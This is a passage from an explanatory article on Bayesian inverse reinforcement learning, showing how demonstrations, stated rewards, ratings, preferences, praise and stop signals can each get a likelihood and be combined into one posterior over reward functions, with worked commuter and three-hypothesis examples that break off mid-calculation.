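# Combining action demonstrations with reward feedback in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

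## Inferring what an expert wants from actions and from stated rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The observed agent, called the expert, may be a person, such as a driver or pilot, or a program. IRL represents the expert's goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how good it is in itself. This reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards and has to find good behaviour. Most IRL methods use only the expert's actions, but people can also state rewards directly, by rating a place or scoring an attempt. Bayesian IRL can use both kinds of evidence because it assigns a probability to every candidate reward function and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

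### A walk home as a decision process

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. For a commuter walking home from a station, the states could be the station, park, street, corner and home. At the station the commuter has two actions: cut through the park, which leads straight home, or take the street, which leads to the corner and then home, one step longer. The transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each place after each action. Here every action has a certain result, but an MDP could also include a park gate that is locked one evening in ten. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the commuter got there.

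Suppose home is worth 10, the park is muddy and worth −2, and every other place is worth 0. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. This is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3 through the park and 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 by the street.

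A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The commuter's only real choice is at the station, so the Q-values there are the two returns, 6.3 and 7.29, and the optimal policy is to take the street.

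### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Now suppose an observer knows the map and watches the commuter take the street, but can't see the rewards and wants to infer the reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument for doing this instead of copying the behaviour: even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still applies and can be used to find a new policy.

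That only works if the observer has found the right reward function, and many fit the evidence. If home is worth 10, any value below −0.9 for the park makes the street the better route. Doubling every reward leaves the street the better route. The commuter might instead not mind mud but like a bakery on the street. If the bakery is worth 1, the street returns 8.19 and the park 8.1. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy. They used heuristics to choose one reward function, favouring those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

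Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a commuter with doubled rewards would walk the same way on any map. But the mud and bakery explanations can favor different routes when the map changes. Suppose roadworks add one step to the street. If mud is the reason, the street is still better, 6.56 to 6.3. If the bakery is the reason, the park is now better, 8.1 to 7.46. An observer who knew only that the commuter had preferred the street could not tell which route is now better.

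### Keeping a probability for every reward

Because of this ambiguity, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) does not try to identify a single reward function. It gives the example of an MDP with four states in which the expert's policy keeps returning to one state. From there, the expert stays with probability 0.4 and moves to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the behaviour reasonably well, so choosing one would discard the information that the other two are also plausible.

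Their alternative applies Bayes' rule to reward functions. Write R for a reward hypothesis, meaning one candidate reward function, and D for the evidence:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any evidence. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. P(D) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the results sum to one. The left-hand side is the posterior.

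We can apply this to the walk by giving three hypotheses equal priors and assuming, for simplicity, that the commuter takes the better route four times in five. The commuter's choice of the street then has likelihood 0.8 under the mud and bakery hypotheses and 0.2 under the hypothesis that only getting home matters.

| Reward hypothesis | Park | Street | Home | Return via park | Return via street | Prior | After one walk by the street | After two |
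|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | −2 | 0 | 10 | 6.30 | 7.29 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Bakery | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8.10 | 8.19 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Only home | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The third hypothesis quickly becomes improbable. The first two stay equally probable, and under this likelihood they would remain so even after a thousand walks. Ramachandran and Amir used a smoother rule, in which an action becomes more probable as its Q-value rises, so the likelihood depends on how much better one route is as well as on which one is better. They also assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows the same policy throughout. The second assumption lets them treat each observed step as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities.

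The approach has practical advantages over its predecessors. The observer needs only some of the expert's steps, not the complete policy. The expert can make mistakes, because one walk through the park makes the mud hypothesis less probable but doesn't rule it out. The prior can also include outside knowledge. In a planning problem, for example, one expects high rewards in a few goal states and low rewards nearly everywhere else, and Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior of that shape.

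Someone who has to act still needs a single policy, and they proved that the policy minimising expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward function. After one observed walk, the average reward in the example is −0.89 for the park and 0.44 for the street. With the roadworks, this gives the park a value of 7.30 and the street 6.96, so a robot sent on the commuter's behalf should take the park. If mud was the reason, this is the wrong choice, but the loss is only 0.26. Taking the street when the bakery was the reason would give a loss of 0.64.

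In simulations on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered both rewards and policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. One was a learning program kept from reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. This is decent evidence that the method works with imperfect experts, although people may make different kinds of mistakes.

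### Why ask for rewards as well

A single answer from the commuter to "how much do you dislike the park?" would do much to separate the effect of the mud from that of the bakery, which the walks in the table could never do. An action reflects its Q-value, which combines the rewards of everything that follows. The observer therefore sees only the total, whereas a stated reward concerns only one place. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the expert's own paths.

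Sometimes the person cannot supply useful actions. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a user who wants an agent to learn its way through a complicated maze. The user may be very bad at navigating it but knows what success looks like, and can let the agent explore and reward it for getting out. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter. The trainer would have to become an expert before demonstrating anything, but could judge whether a flight went well without that expertise.

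Experts who can demonstrate a task but not state its reward are at least as common as those who can state the reward but not demonstrate the task. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what you are optimizing when you ride a bicycle. Most riders could demonstrate for an hour without ever stating a reward as a number. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down how the different aims trade off. Arora and Doshi illustrate the difficulty with a car merging onto a motorway. A reward of +1 for closing the speed gap between the merging car and the traffic, and −1 for widening it, captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind. Adding those distances requires more terms and more tuning by trial and error.

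Demonstrations have also been used to teach helicopter flight. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers used IRL to learn an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used those preferences to train a real remote-controlled helicopter. The choice of evidence therefore depends on the person as much as on the task, since a skilled pilot can demonstrate a flight while a spectator can only judge one. Many people can do some of both, and a method that accepts only one kind of evidence discards the other.

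Stated rewards, however, can be hard to interpret. Knox and Stone insist that a trainer's signal is different from the reward in an MDP. A trainer who presses "good" as the commuter turns into the street has already thought ahead to the dry walk home. The press judges the action, so it is closer to a Q-value than to the reward for being in the street. Their agent therefore picks the action it predicts will earn the most immediate approval, without adding up future approval as a reinforcement learner adds up reward. They also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case the same press would mean something different on the first day and the tenth. Melo and Lopes cite studies in which untrained users teaching robots often gave rewards in anticipation, to steer the next move, and their feedback had no obvious interpretation as either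 a reward function or a policy. A reported value for a state, such as "the park is worth −2 to me", is much easier to interpret, provided that the person is really rating the state itself.

### From 2007 to 2026

The two kinds of evidence came together gradually. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir set up Bayesian inference over reward functions from actions alone. Two years later Knox and Stone's TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") learned from a trainer's positive and negative signals, with no demonstrations. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) added an explicit sequence of rewards to the Bayesian model, but nobody reported these rewards, so they had to be inferred from the expert's behaviour. In 2013 Melo and Lopes combined both sources, using state-action pairs and state-reward pairs to update the same probabilities.

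Later work widened the range of feedback. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treated demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, reward and punishment, and even switching a robot off as approximately rational choices from a set of options, where each choice can update the same belief about the reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) expressed many kinds of feedback as orderings and used them to learn from preferences and demonstrations of mixed quality. In February 2026, Baur and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate a single posterior from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) addresses the teacher's problem of choosing the environments and feedback that would narrow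 down the reward most.

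## Writing a likelihood for each kind of evidence

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every piece of evidence. For an action, the likelihood describes how reliably the commuter picks the better route. For a stated reward, it describes what the commuter is reporting and how accurately. Both likelihoods are assumptions about the commuter, and changing them can make the same evidence favour a different hypothesis.

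### Actions

The most common likelihood for actions is the Boltzmann-rational one, in which an action becomes exponentially more probable as its Q-value rises:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s if R is the true reward function, and the sum runs over every action b available in that state. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches one. Between these extremes, the relative probability of two actions depends on the difference between their Q-values. With β = 1, an action is 2.7 times as probable as one whose Q-value is lower by 1, and 7.4 times as probable as one whose Q-value is lower by 2.

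The table gives the likelihood of one walk by the street, first under the four-in-five rule from the earlier example and then under the Boltzmann model.

| Reward hypothesis | Q-value of street minus park | Four-in-five rule | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Bakery | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Only home | −0.81 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

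Unlike the four-in-five rule, the Boltzmann model can distinguish a commuter who hates mud from one who loves the bakery. Taking the park lowers the mud-hater's reward by 0.99 but the bakery-lover's by only 0.09, so with β = 1 the bakery-lover should take the park nearly half the time. Ten walks by the street therefore favour the mud explanation by about 28 to 1. This inference is sound only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the commuter takes the street out of habit, the ten walks carry no information about how much better the street is, and the model's confidence is unjustified.

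Ramachandran and Amir introduced this likelihood to Bayesian IRL, writing α where this example has β. Anyone who implements it from their paper should keep the denominator. Their formula for the posterior treats it as a constant, but it contains the Q-values, which change with the reward hypothesis. Without it, a walk by the street favours the bakery over mud by 2.5 to 1, only because the street returns 8.19 under the bakery hypothesis and 7.29 under mud. Mud and "only home" would also get the same score, since the street returns 7.29 under both, even though the street is the wrong route for someone who only wants to get home. Baur and colleagues write out the denominator for every step.

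Melo and Lopes use a coarser noise model, which gives one probability to every action that is optimal under the hypothesis and the same lower probability to every other action. (They call these probabilities γ and β, which are unrelated to the discount factor and the rationality parameter.) The four-in-five rule is this model with two actions. With five actions and a probability of 0.8 for the best, each of the other four gets 0.05, however bad it is.

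Ties between optimal actions complicate this. If two actions are optimal under one hypothesis and only one is optimal under another, the first hypothesis has to split its probability between two actions, so the noise levels differ between hypotheses. Melo and Lopes therefore also give a pooled version, in which a hypothesis gets the high probability if the observed action is anywhere in its set of optimal actions, and one minus that probability if it isn't. They point out that this version eliminates hypotheses more slowly. A worse weakness is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so that hypothesis gets 0.8 whatever the commuter does, and no demonstration can count against it. Anyone using the pooled version has to leave such hypotheses out from the start.

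A third option is the maximum causal entropy model, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The policy comes from three equations, in which γ is the discount factor:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

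The last line has the same form as the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but the Q-values are different. A Boltzmann-rational expert may err now but values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. The maximum causal entropy model replaces the usual maximum over later actions with a "soft" maximum, which rises with the number of good options.

The two models give the same probabilities for the walk home because the commuter has only one real choice. Now suppose two equally good pavements lead from the corner to home. The second pavement doesn't change the probabilities in the Boltzmann model, because it doesn't improve the best return. The maximum causal entropy model adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of the corner. Discounted back to the station, this is 0.56, which raises the probability of taking the street under the mud hypothesis from 0.73 to 0.83. That increase seems odd for pavements,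 though it may be reasonable for a driver who likes to keep alternatives open.

Maximum causal entropy IRL differs from an older method, plain maximum entropy IRL, when outcomes are uncertain. The plain version gives each complete trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The two methods are equivalent when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, Gleave and Toyer warn that multiplying the plain version by the transition probabilities implies an expert who seeks risk. For example, if a safe route returns 5 and a shortcut returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, the shortcut's expected return is only 1, and maximum causal entropy gives it a probability of about 0.02. The plain version treats the expert as able to choose the outcome, and it gives the shortcut 0.94 because the exponential of 10 outweighs the other terms even when multiplied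 by one tenth.

The Boltzmann model is a good default for experts who take more care when more is at stake, provided the Q-values are in meaningful units. The two-level model is better when slips have nothing to do with the stakes, as with a misheard instruction or a faulty sensor, or when the builder trusts a hypothesis to rank the actions but not to measure the gaps between them. Maximum causal entropy is most attractive for long tasks with many choices, partly because it has scaled to continuous control problems. Another reason to start with Boltzmann is that, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it tolerates a wrong description of the expert much better than an assumption of perfect optimality does, with maximum causal entropy somewhere between. None of these models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability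 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically, not exponentially as in this example, and are often sensitive to risk.

### Reported values, scores and ratings

Suppose the commuter says that the park is worth −2. The simplest assumption is that this is the reward of that state plus some random error, with a Gaussian distribution:

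P(u | s, R) = exp(−(u − R(s))² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Here u is the reported value and σ is the standard deviation of the error. With σ = 1, the report of −2 has a density of 0.40 under the mud hypothesis, where the park is worth −2, and 0.05 under the other two, where it is worth 0. It therefore favours mud over the bakery by 7.4 to 1, as much as six walks by the street do under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If σ is 2, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Reports about home, however accurate, would not help distinguish the hypotheses, because home is worth 10 under all three.

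Melo and Lopes use this likelihood for their state-reward pairs, but their printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, so it would favour whichever hypothesis is furthest from the report. With the sign corrected, their σ is twice the variance, so σ = 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.

A score for a whole walk needs only one change to the formula. The return G(τ) of the trajectory τ takes the place of the reward of the state:

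P(g | τ, R) = exp(−(g − G(τ))² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

If the commuter scores a walk through the park at 6.5 and σ is 1, the density of that score is 0.39 under the mud hypothesis, where the walk returns 6.3. The density is 0.11 under the bakery and "only home" hypotheses, where the walk returns 8.1. A score for a walk by the street could distinguish the bakery hypothesis from the other two, but it could never distinguish mud from "only home", because the street walk returns 7.29 under both.

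The builder also has to decide whether the person discounts rewards. Someone who looks back on the muddy walk and adds up its rewards without discounting would score it −2 + 10 = 8. The discounted return is 6.3 under the mud hypothesis and 8.1 under the others, so the formula would favour the others by about 4 to 1, even though the mud hypothesis was true and the person reported honestly.

Most people would sooner give a walk three stars than a score of 6.5. Stars have an order, but the step from two to three may not be worth the same as the step from four to five. For such ratings Baur and colleagues use the ordered logit, a standard model from statistics. It assumes that the person has a private impression of the trajectory, equal to its return plus noise, and a series of cutpoints that divide the scale of impressions into bands. The rating is the band into which the impression falls:

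P(y = k | τ, R) = F(c_k − G(τ)) − F(c_(k−1) − G(τ)), with F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The cutpoints c rise from minus infinity, below the lowest rating, to plus infinity, above the highest, and need not be evenly spaced. Suppose the commuter rates walks as poor, fair or good, with cutpoints at 7 and 8. A rating of "poor" for the park walk has a probability of 0.67 under the mud hypothesis and 0.25 under the others. The corresponding probabilities are 0.15 and 0.52 for "good", and 0.18 and 0.23 for "fair", so a "fair" rating hardly helps distinguish mud from the other hypotheses.

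The cutpoints matter as much as the rating. If the commuter is stern, with cutpoints at 9 and 10, "poor" has a probability of 0.94 under mud and 0.71 under the others. "Poor" now favours mud by only 1.3 to 1, down from 2.7 to 1, because this commuter calls most walks poor. A builder who doesn't know the cutpoints has to infer them along with the reward.

### Preferences and the regret model

Asking which of two walks was better avoids both numbers and cutpoints. The usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model:

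P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂ | R) = exp(β × G(τ₁)) / (exp(β × G(τ₁)) + exp(β × G(τ₂)))

With β = 1, the probability of preferring the street walk to the park walk is 0.73, 0.52 and 0.31 under the three hypotheses. These equal the Boltzmann probabilities of taking the street, because the commuter had only those two routes. On larger maps, preferences have the advantage that the questioner chooses which two walks to compare and can include walks the commuter would never take.

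The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare sums of reward, which is doubtful when they see only short clips. Suppose only getting home earns reward, and a friend compares two clips of the commuter's first step, one into the park and one into the street. Neither step earns any reward, so the formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5. But the friend knows the map and can see that the park is quicker. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. The step into the street gives up 0.81 of return, so with β = 1 the friend should prefer it with probability 0.31. In tests with human preferences, the regret model did better than the summed-reward model. Given unlimited preferences of the kind it assumes, the regret model also provably identifies the optimal policies,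 which the summed-reward model cannot guarantee.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people answer by regret but the builder assumes summed reward, the learner recovers the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. The optimal advantage is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the best action in that state, and it depends on the map as well as on the person's tastes. Under the mud hypothesis, the advantage of entering the park is −0.99 today and −0.26 once roadworks lengthen the street, although the commuter dislikes mud just as much.

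### Rewards that someone wrote by hand

Sometimes a person supplies an entire reward function. The commuter, for example, might program an errand robot with "home 10, park −2, everything else 0". *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a complete reward function is only evidence about the true reward. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably by dirt paths and not across grass. She never thinks of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that lava is safe.

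They call the written reward a proxy and assume that a designer is more likely to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

P(proxy | R, M) = exp(β × expected G(τ) when the robot follows the proxy in M) / Z(R)

M is the training environment, G is the return under the true reward R, and β now measures how good the person is at designing rewards. Z(R) sums the same exponential over every proxy the person might have written.

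Suppose the commuter had two possible proxies, one that sends the robot by the street and one that sends it through the park, and wrote the first. With β = 1 its likelihood is 0.73 under mud and 0.52 under the bakery, the same as for one walk by the street. So a written "−2" for the park favours mud by only 1.4 to 1, whereas a spoken "−2" favoured it by 7.4 to 1 under the Gaussian model. Which model is right depends on how the commuter arrived at the number. The Gaussian model is right if the commuter was reporting how unpleasant the park is, but not if they adjusted the number until the robot took the right route, because −1 or −5 would then have worked just as well.

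Z(R) is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling a limited number of proxies, or replace the sum over proxies with one over trajectories. The second approximation amounts to working out how the robot would behave in training under the proxy, pretending that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and running ordinary IRL. In their simulated tests, an agent that combined this inference with cautious planning went around the lava, while one that treated the proxy as the true reward drove through it.

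A designer can also write a separate proxy for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these proxies as independent given the true reward, so their likelihoods multiply. Suppose the commuter writes a second proxy for the map with roadworks, and it too sends the robot by the street. The second proxy has a likelihood of 0.56 under mud and 0.35 under the bakery, and the two proxies together favour mud by 2.3 to 1.

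### Praise and blame

As Knox and Stone warned, a trainer's praise is not the reward in an MDP, so it doesn't belong in the first Gaussian formula. Experiments show how far the two can differ. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The teachers could send rewards between −1 and 1 at any time and attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the learning program treated each one as a reward for the current state.

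Many teachers used rewards to steer Sophie. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which makes sense as a hint to pick it up but not as a reward for progress on the cake. Eight teachers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last. On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive, and most people already favored praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. They also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they saw that the rewards worked.

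Thomaz and Breazeal built on this study in *Teachable robots* (2008). According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), they then gave some teachers a separate way to send guidance, and Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. This separation is attractive for writing a likelihood because a hint about the next action and a verdict on the last one need different formulas, and asking people which they mean is much easier than inferring it. The likelihood also needs to correct for trainers' bias towards praise. A simple way is to add a separate constant for each trainer to the Gaussian's mean, so that mild praise from a generous trainer counts as neutral.

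A harder problem is that trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. At first, some people's dogs walked straight through the forbidden cells, some avoided them by a needlessly long route, and some took the best permitted route. After two rounds, every dog took the long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback for the first step of that route averaged +9.8 from people whose dog had crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had always taken the long route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

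The state and the action were the same in all three groups, so no reward for that step can explain both the praise and the blame. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the state's value, both calculated for the learner's current policy π:

A(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

An action is good in this sense if it is better than what the learner normally does in that state. Praise for an action should therefore fade as the learner adopts it, and a trainer can praise a mediocre action when the learner is a beginner but criticize it once the learner has improved. To get a likelihood, we can replace R(s) with the advantage A(s, a) in the Gaussian formula.

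Treating feedback as a reward rather than an advantage can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a robot that has always cut through the park takes the street for once, and the commuter gives it +1. In the table, we treat that +1 first as the reward of the street and then as the advantage of taking it, with σ = 1 in both cases.

| Reward hypothesis | Reward of the street | Advantage of taking the street | Likelihood of +1 as a reward | Likelihood of +1 as an advantage |
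|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 0 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Bakery | 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Only home | 0 | −0.81 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

If the praise is a reward, the street must contain something nice, and the bakery is the best explanation. If it is an advantage, the robot has just avoided something unpleasant, and mud is the best explanation. Once the robot takes the street every day, the advantage is zero under all three hypotheses, so praise for taking it no longer helps to tell them apart. A builder who uses this likelihood therefore has to record how the learner was behaving when each piece of feedback arrived. Strictly, the likelihood depends on the trainer's impression of that behaviour, which may be out of date.

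The advantage model doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly. A dog that repeats its usual long route has an advantage of about zero, yet its trainers gave it the harshest average score, although the difference from the good dog's score was not statistically significant. Perhaps they expected some improvement after two rounds of training. The model also doesn't match the behavior of Sophie's teachers. The advantage averages zero over the learner's own choices, a fact that *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses in its proofs, so praise and blame should balance out. People who praise 70% of the time would therefore need to blame much more strongly than they praise. Even so, the advantage explains how the same step can earn both praise and blame, which a fixed reward can't.

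The usual delay in human feedback, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, also makes the likelihood harder to write. Their physical robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so each button press referred to a decision made 6 to 24 decisions earlier. At that speed, the likelihood has to either spread each press over several recent actions or, as their program does, shift it back by a fixed delay.

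Stopping a robot is a stronger form of blame. Baur and colleagues assume that the supervisor's patience runs out as mistakes accumulate. Let Δ be the return that a step gives up compared with the best action. The probability of a stop at step t, if none has happened before, is

h(t) = 1 − exp(−λ × Σ ρ^(t−i) × Δ_i)

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t, λ measures how strict the supervisor is, and ρ makes older mistakes count for less. The likelihood of a stop at step t is h(t) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step. With λ = 1, a stop as soon as the robot turns into the park has a probability of 0.63 under mud and 0.09 under the bakery. Under "only home" it is exactly zero, because the park is then the best route. One accidental press of the stop button would rule that hypothesis out for good, so it would be prudent to add a small probability of a stop for no reason.

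### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Several of these formulas have the same shape: the exponential of something the person wants, divided by a sum over the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues made this into a general recipe, which they call reward-rational choice. The modeller first lists the options the person could have chosen, then connects each option to robot behaviour through what they call a grounding function. The person is more likely to choose options that lead to higher returns:

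P(c | R, C) = exp(β × expected G(τ) for option c) / Σ exp(β × expected G(τ) for option c′)

C is the set of options, and the sum runs over every c′ in C. The table shows how different kinds of feedback fit into this form.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
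| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any trajectory that obeys it, all equally likely |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
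| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The Bradley-Terry model and inverse reward design are direct instances, and the Boltzmann model for actions is a variant in which the options are single actions and Q-values replace returns. The treatment of praise and blame also suggests an explanation for the dog experiment. If trainers compare the outcome with their expectations, and expect more of a dog after two rounds of practice, they will blame a dog that only repeats its earlier behavior.

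The exponential form has some justification beyond convenience, since Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for a good enough option. If we know only that someone's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best return, the Boltzmann distribution describes those choices without adding further assumptions. A larger distance means a lower β.

However, reported values and star ratings don't fit this formalism naturally. A commuter who says "−2" is trying to be accurate, not picking the number that leads to the best walk. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't cover every type of feedback. Combining demonstrations with reported values therefore requires at least two kinds of likelihood, one for choices and one for measurements.

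Even where the recipe applies, the modeller still has to supply β, the grounding and the set of options. The set is easy to get wrong because it is visible only in an explicit comparison. Suppose there is a taxi rank at the station, and a taxi goes straight home for a return of 9 under every hypothesis, ignoring the fare. If the set contains only the two walking routes, a walk by the street has a likelihood of 0.73 under mud and 0.52 under the bakery. If the modeller adds the taxi, the likelihoods become 0.14 and 0.24, and the walk now favours the bakery, because turning down a taxi makes more sense for someone who has a reason to be in the street. But if the commuter never knew about the taxi rank, this conclusion comes entirely from the modeller's mistake. The modeller can also make the set too large by including a route that is closed. On an evening when the park gate is locked, the street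 is the only option, so its likelihood is 1 under every hypothesis and the walk provides no evidence.

Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that a wrong choice set can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Comparisons carry less of this risk because the modeller knows which two trajectories the person was choosing between. Demonstrations give more information because the person has implicitly rejected so many alternatives, but the modeller has to guess what those alternatives were.

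When a system accepts several kinds of feedback, the person also chooses which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and give it a likelihood of the same form. If someone switches the robot off instead of nudging it onto a better path, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough. This inference again depends on the options, because it fails if the person didn't know that the robot would respond to a nudge.

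## Combining the likelihoods in one posterior, with a worked example

Suppose an observer has some recorded actions, A, and some feedback, F, from the same person. Bayes' rule applies to the two together:

P(R | A, F) = P(A, F | R) × P(R) / P(A, F)

The likelihood P(A, F | R) now covers two kinds of evidence at once. By the ordinary rules of probability it equals P(A | R) × P(F | A, R), where the second term is the probability of the feedback given both the actions and the reward function. If the actions make no difference to the feedback once the reward function is fixed, A drops out of that term:

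P(R | A, F) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(F | R) / P(A, F)

The joint posterior is proportional to the prior times the action likelihood times the feedback likelihood. Each additional type of feedback adds another factor, which is how Baur and colleagues handle their four types.

Dropping A requires actions and feedback to be conditionally independent given the reward function. They can still be related, since a commuter who avoids the park will probably also rate it badly, but the reward function must account for the whole of that relation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption for repeated demonstrations, stating that the person does not consider earlier demonstrations when giving a new one. A teacher who shows the park route for variety, having already shown the street twice, breaks the assumption. So does a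 commuter who rates the park harshly to justify having avoided it, or one whose misreading of the map affects both the walks and the ratings. In the last two cases, multiplying the likelihoods counts the same information twice and makes the posterior too confident.

### Three hypotheses on a small map

Consider a map with one decision. From the start, Left leads to L, where the episode ends. Right leads to M and then to G, where the episode ends. Rewards arrive on entering a place, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first reward counts in full and the reward at G, one step later, counts for 0.9. (In the walk home, even the first place was discounted.)

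The observer considers three reward functions and gives each a prior of one third. H1 assigns a reward of 1 to G, H2 assigns 0.9 to M, and H3 assigns 0.9 to L. Each assigns 0 to everything else.

The observer sees the expert go Right twice. Under H1, going Right returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and under H2 it returns 0.9 immediately. Left returns nothing under either. Under H3 the values are reversed. With β = 2, the Boltzmann likelihood of one Right under H1 or H2 is

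exp(2 × 0.9) / (exp(2 × 0.9) + exp(0)) = 6.05 / 7.05 = 0.858

and under H3 it is 1 / 7.05 = 0.142. Squaring these gives 0.736 and 0.020 for two Rights. The priors are equal, so dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three, about 1.49, gives the posterior from actions alone: 0.493, 0.493 and 0.013.

The expert also reports that M is worth 0.1, and the observer assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. M is worth 0 under H1 and H3, so the report is off by 0.1. Under H2 it is off by 0.8. Leaving out the constant in front of the Gaussian, which is the same for all three, the likelihoods are

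exp(−0.1² / (2 × 0.4²)) = 0.969 and exp(−0.8² / (2 × 0.4²)) = 0.135

These likelihoods sum to 2.07 over the three hypotheses, so the report alone gives probabilities of 0.467, 0.065 and 0.467. To combine the sources, we multiply the two likelihoods for each hypothesis and divide each product by the sum of the products, 0.833.

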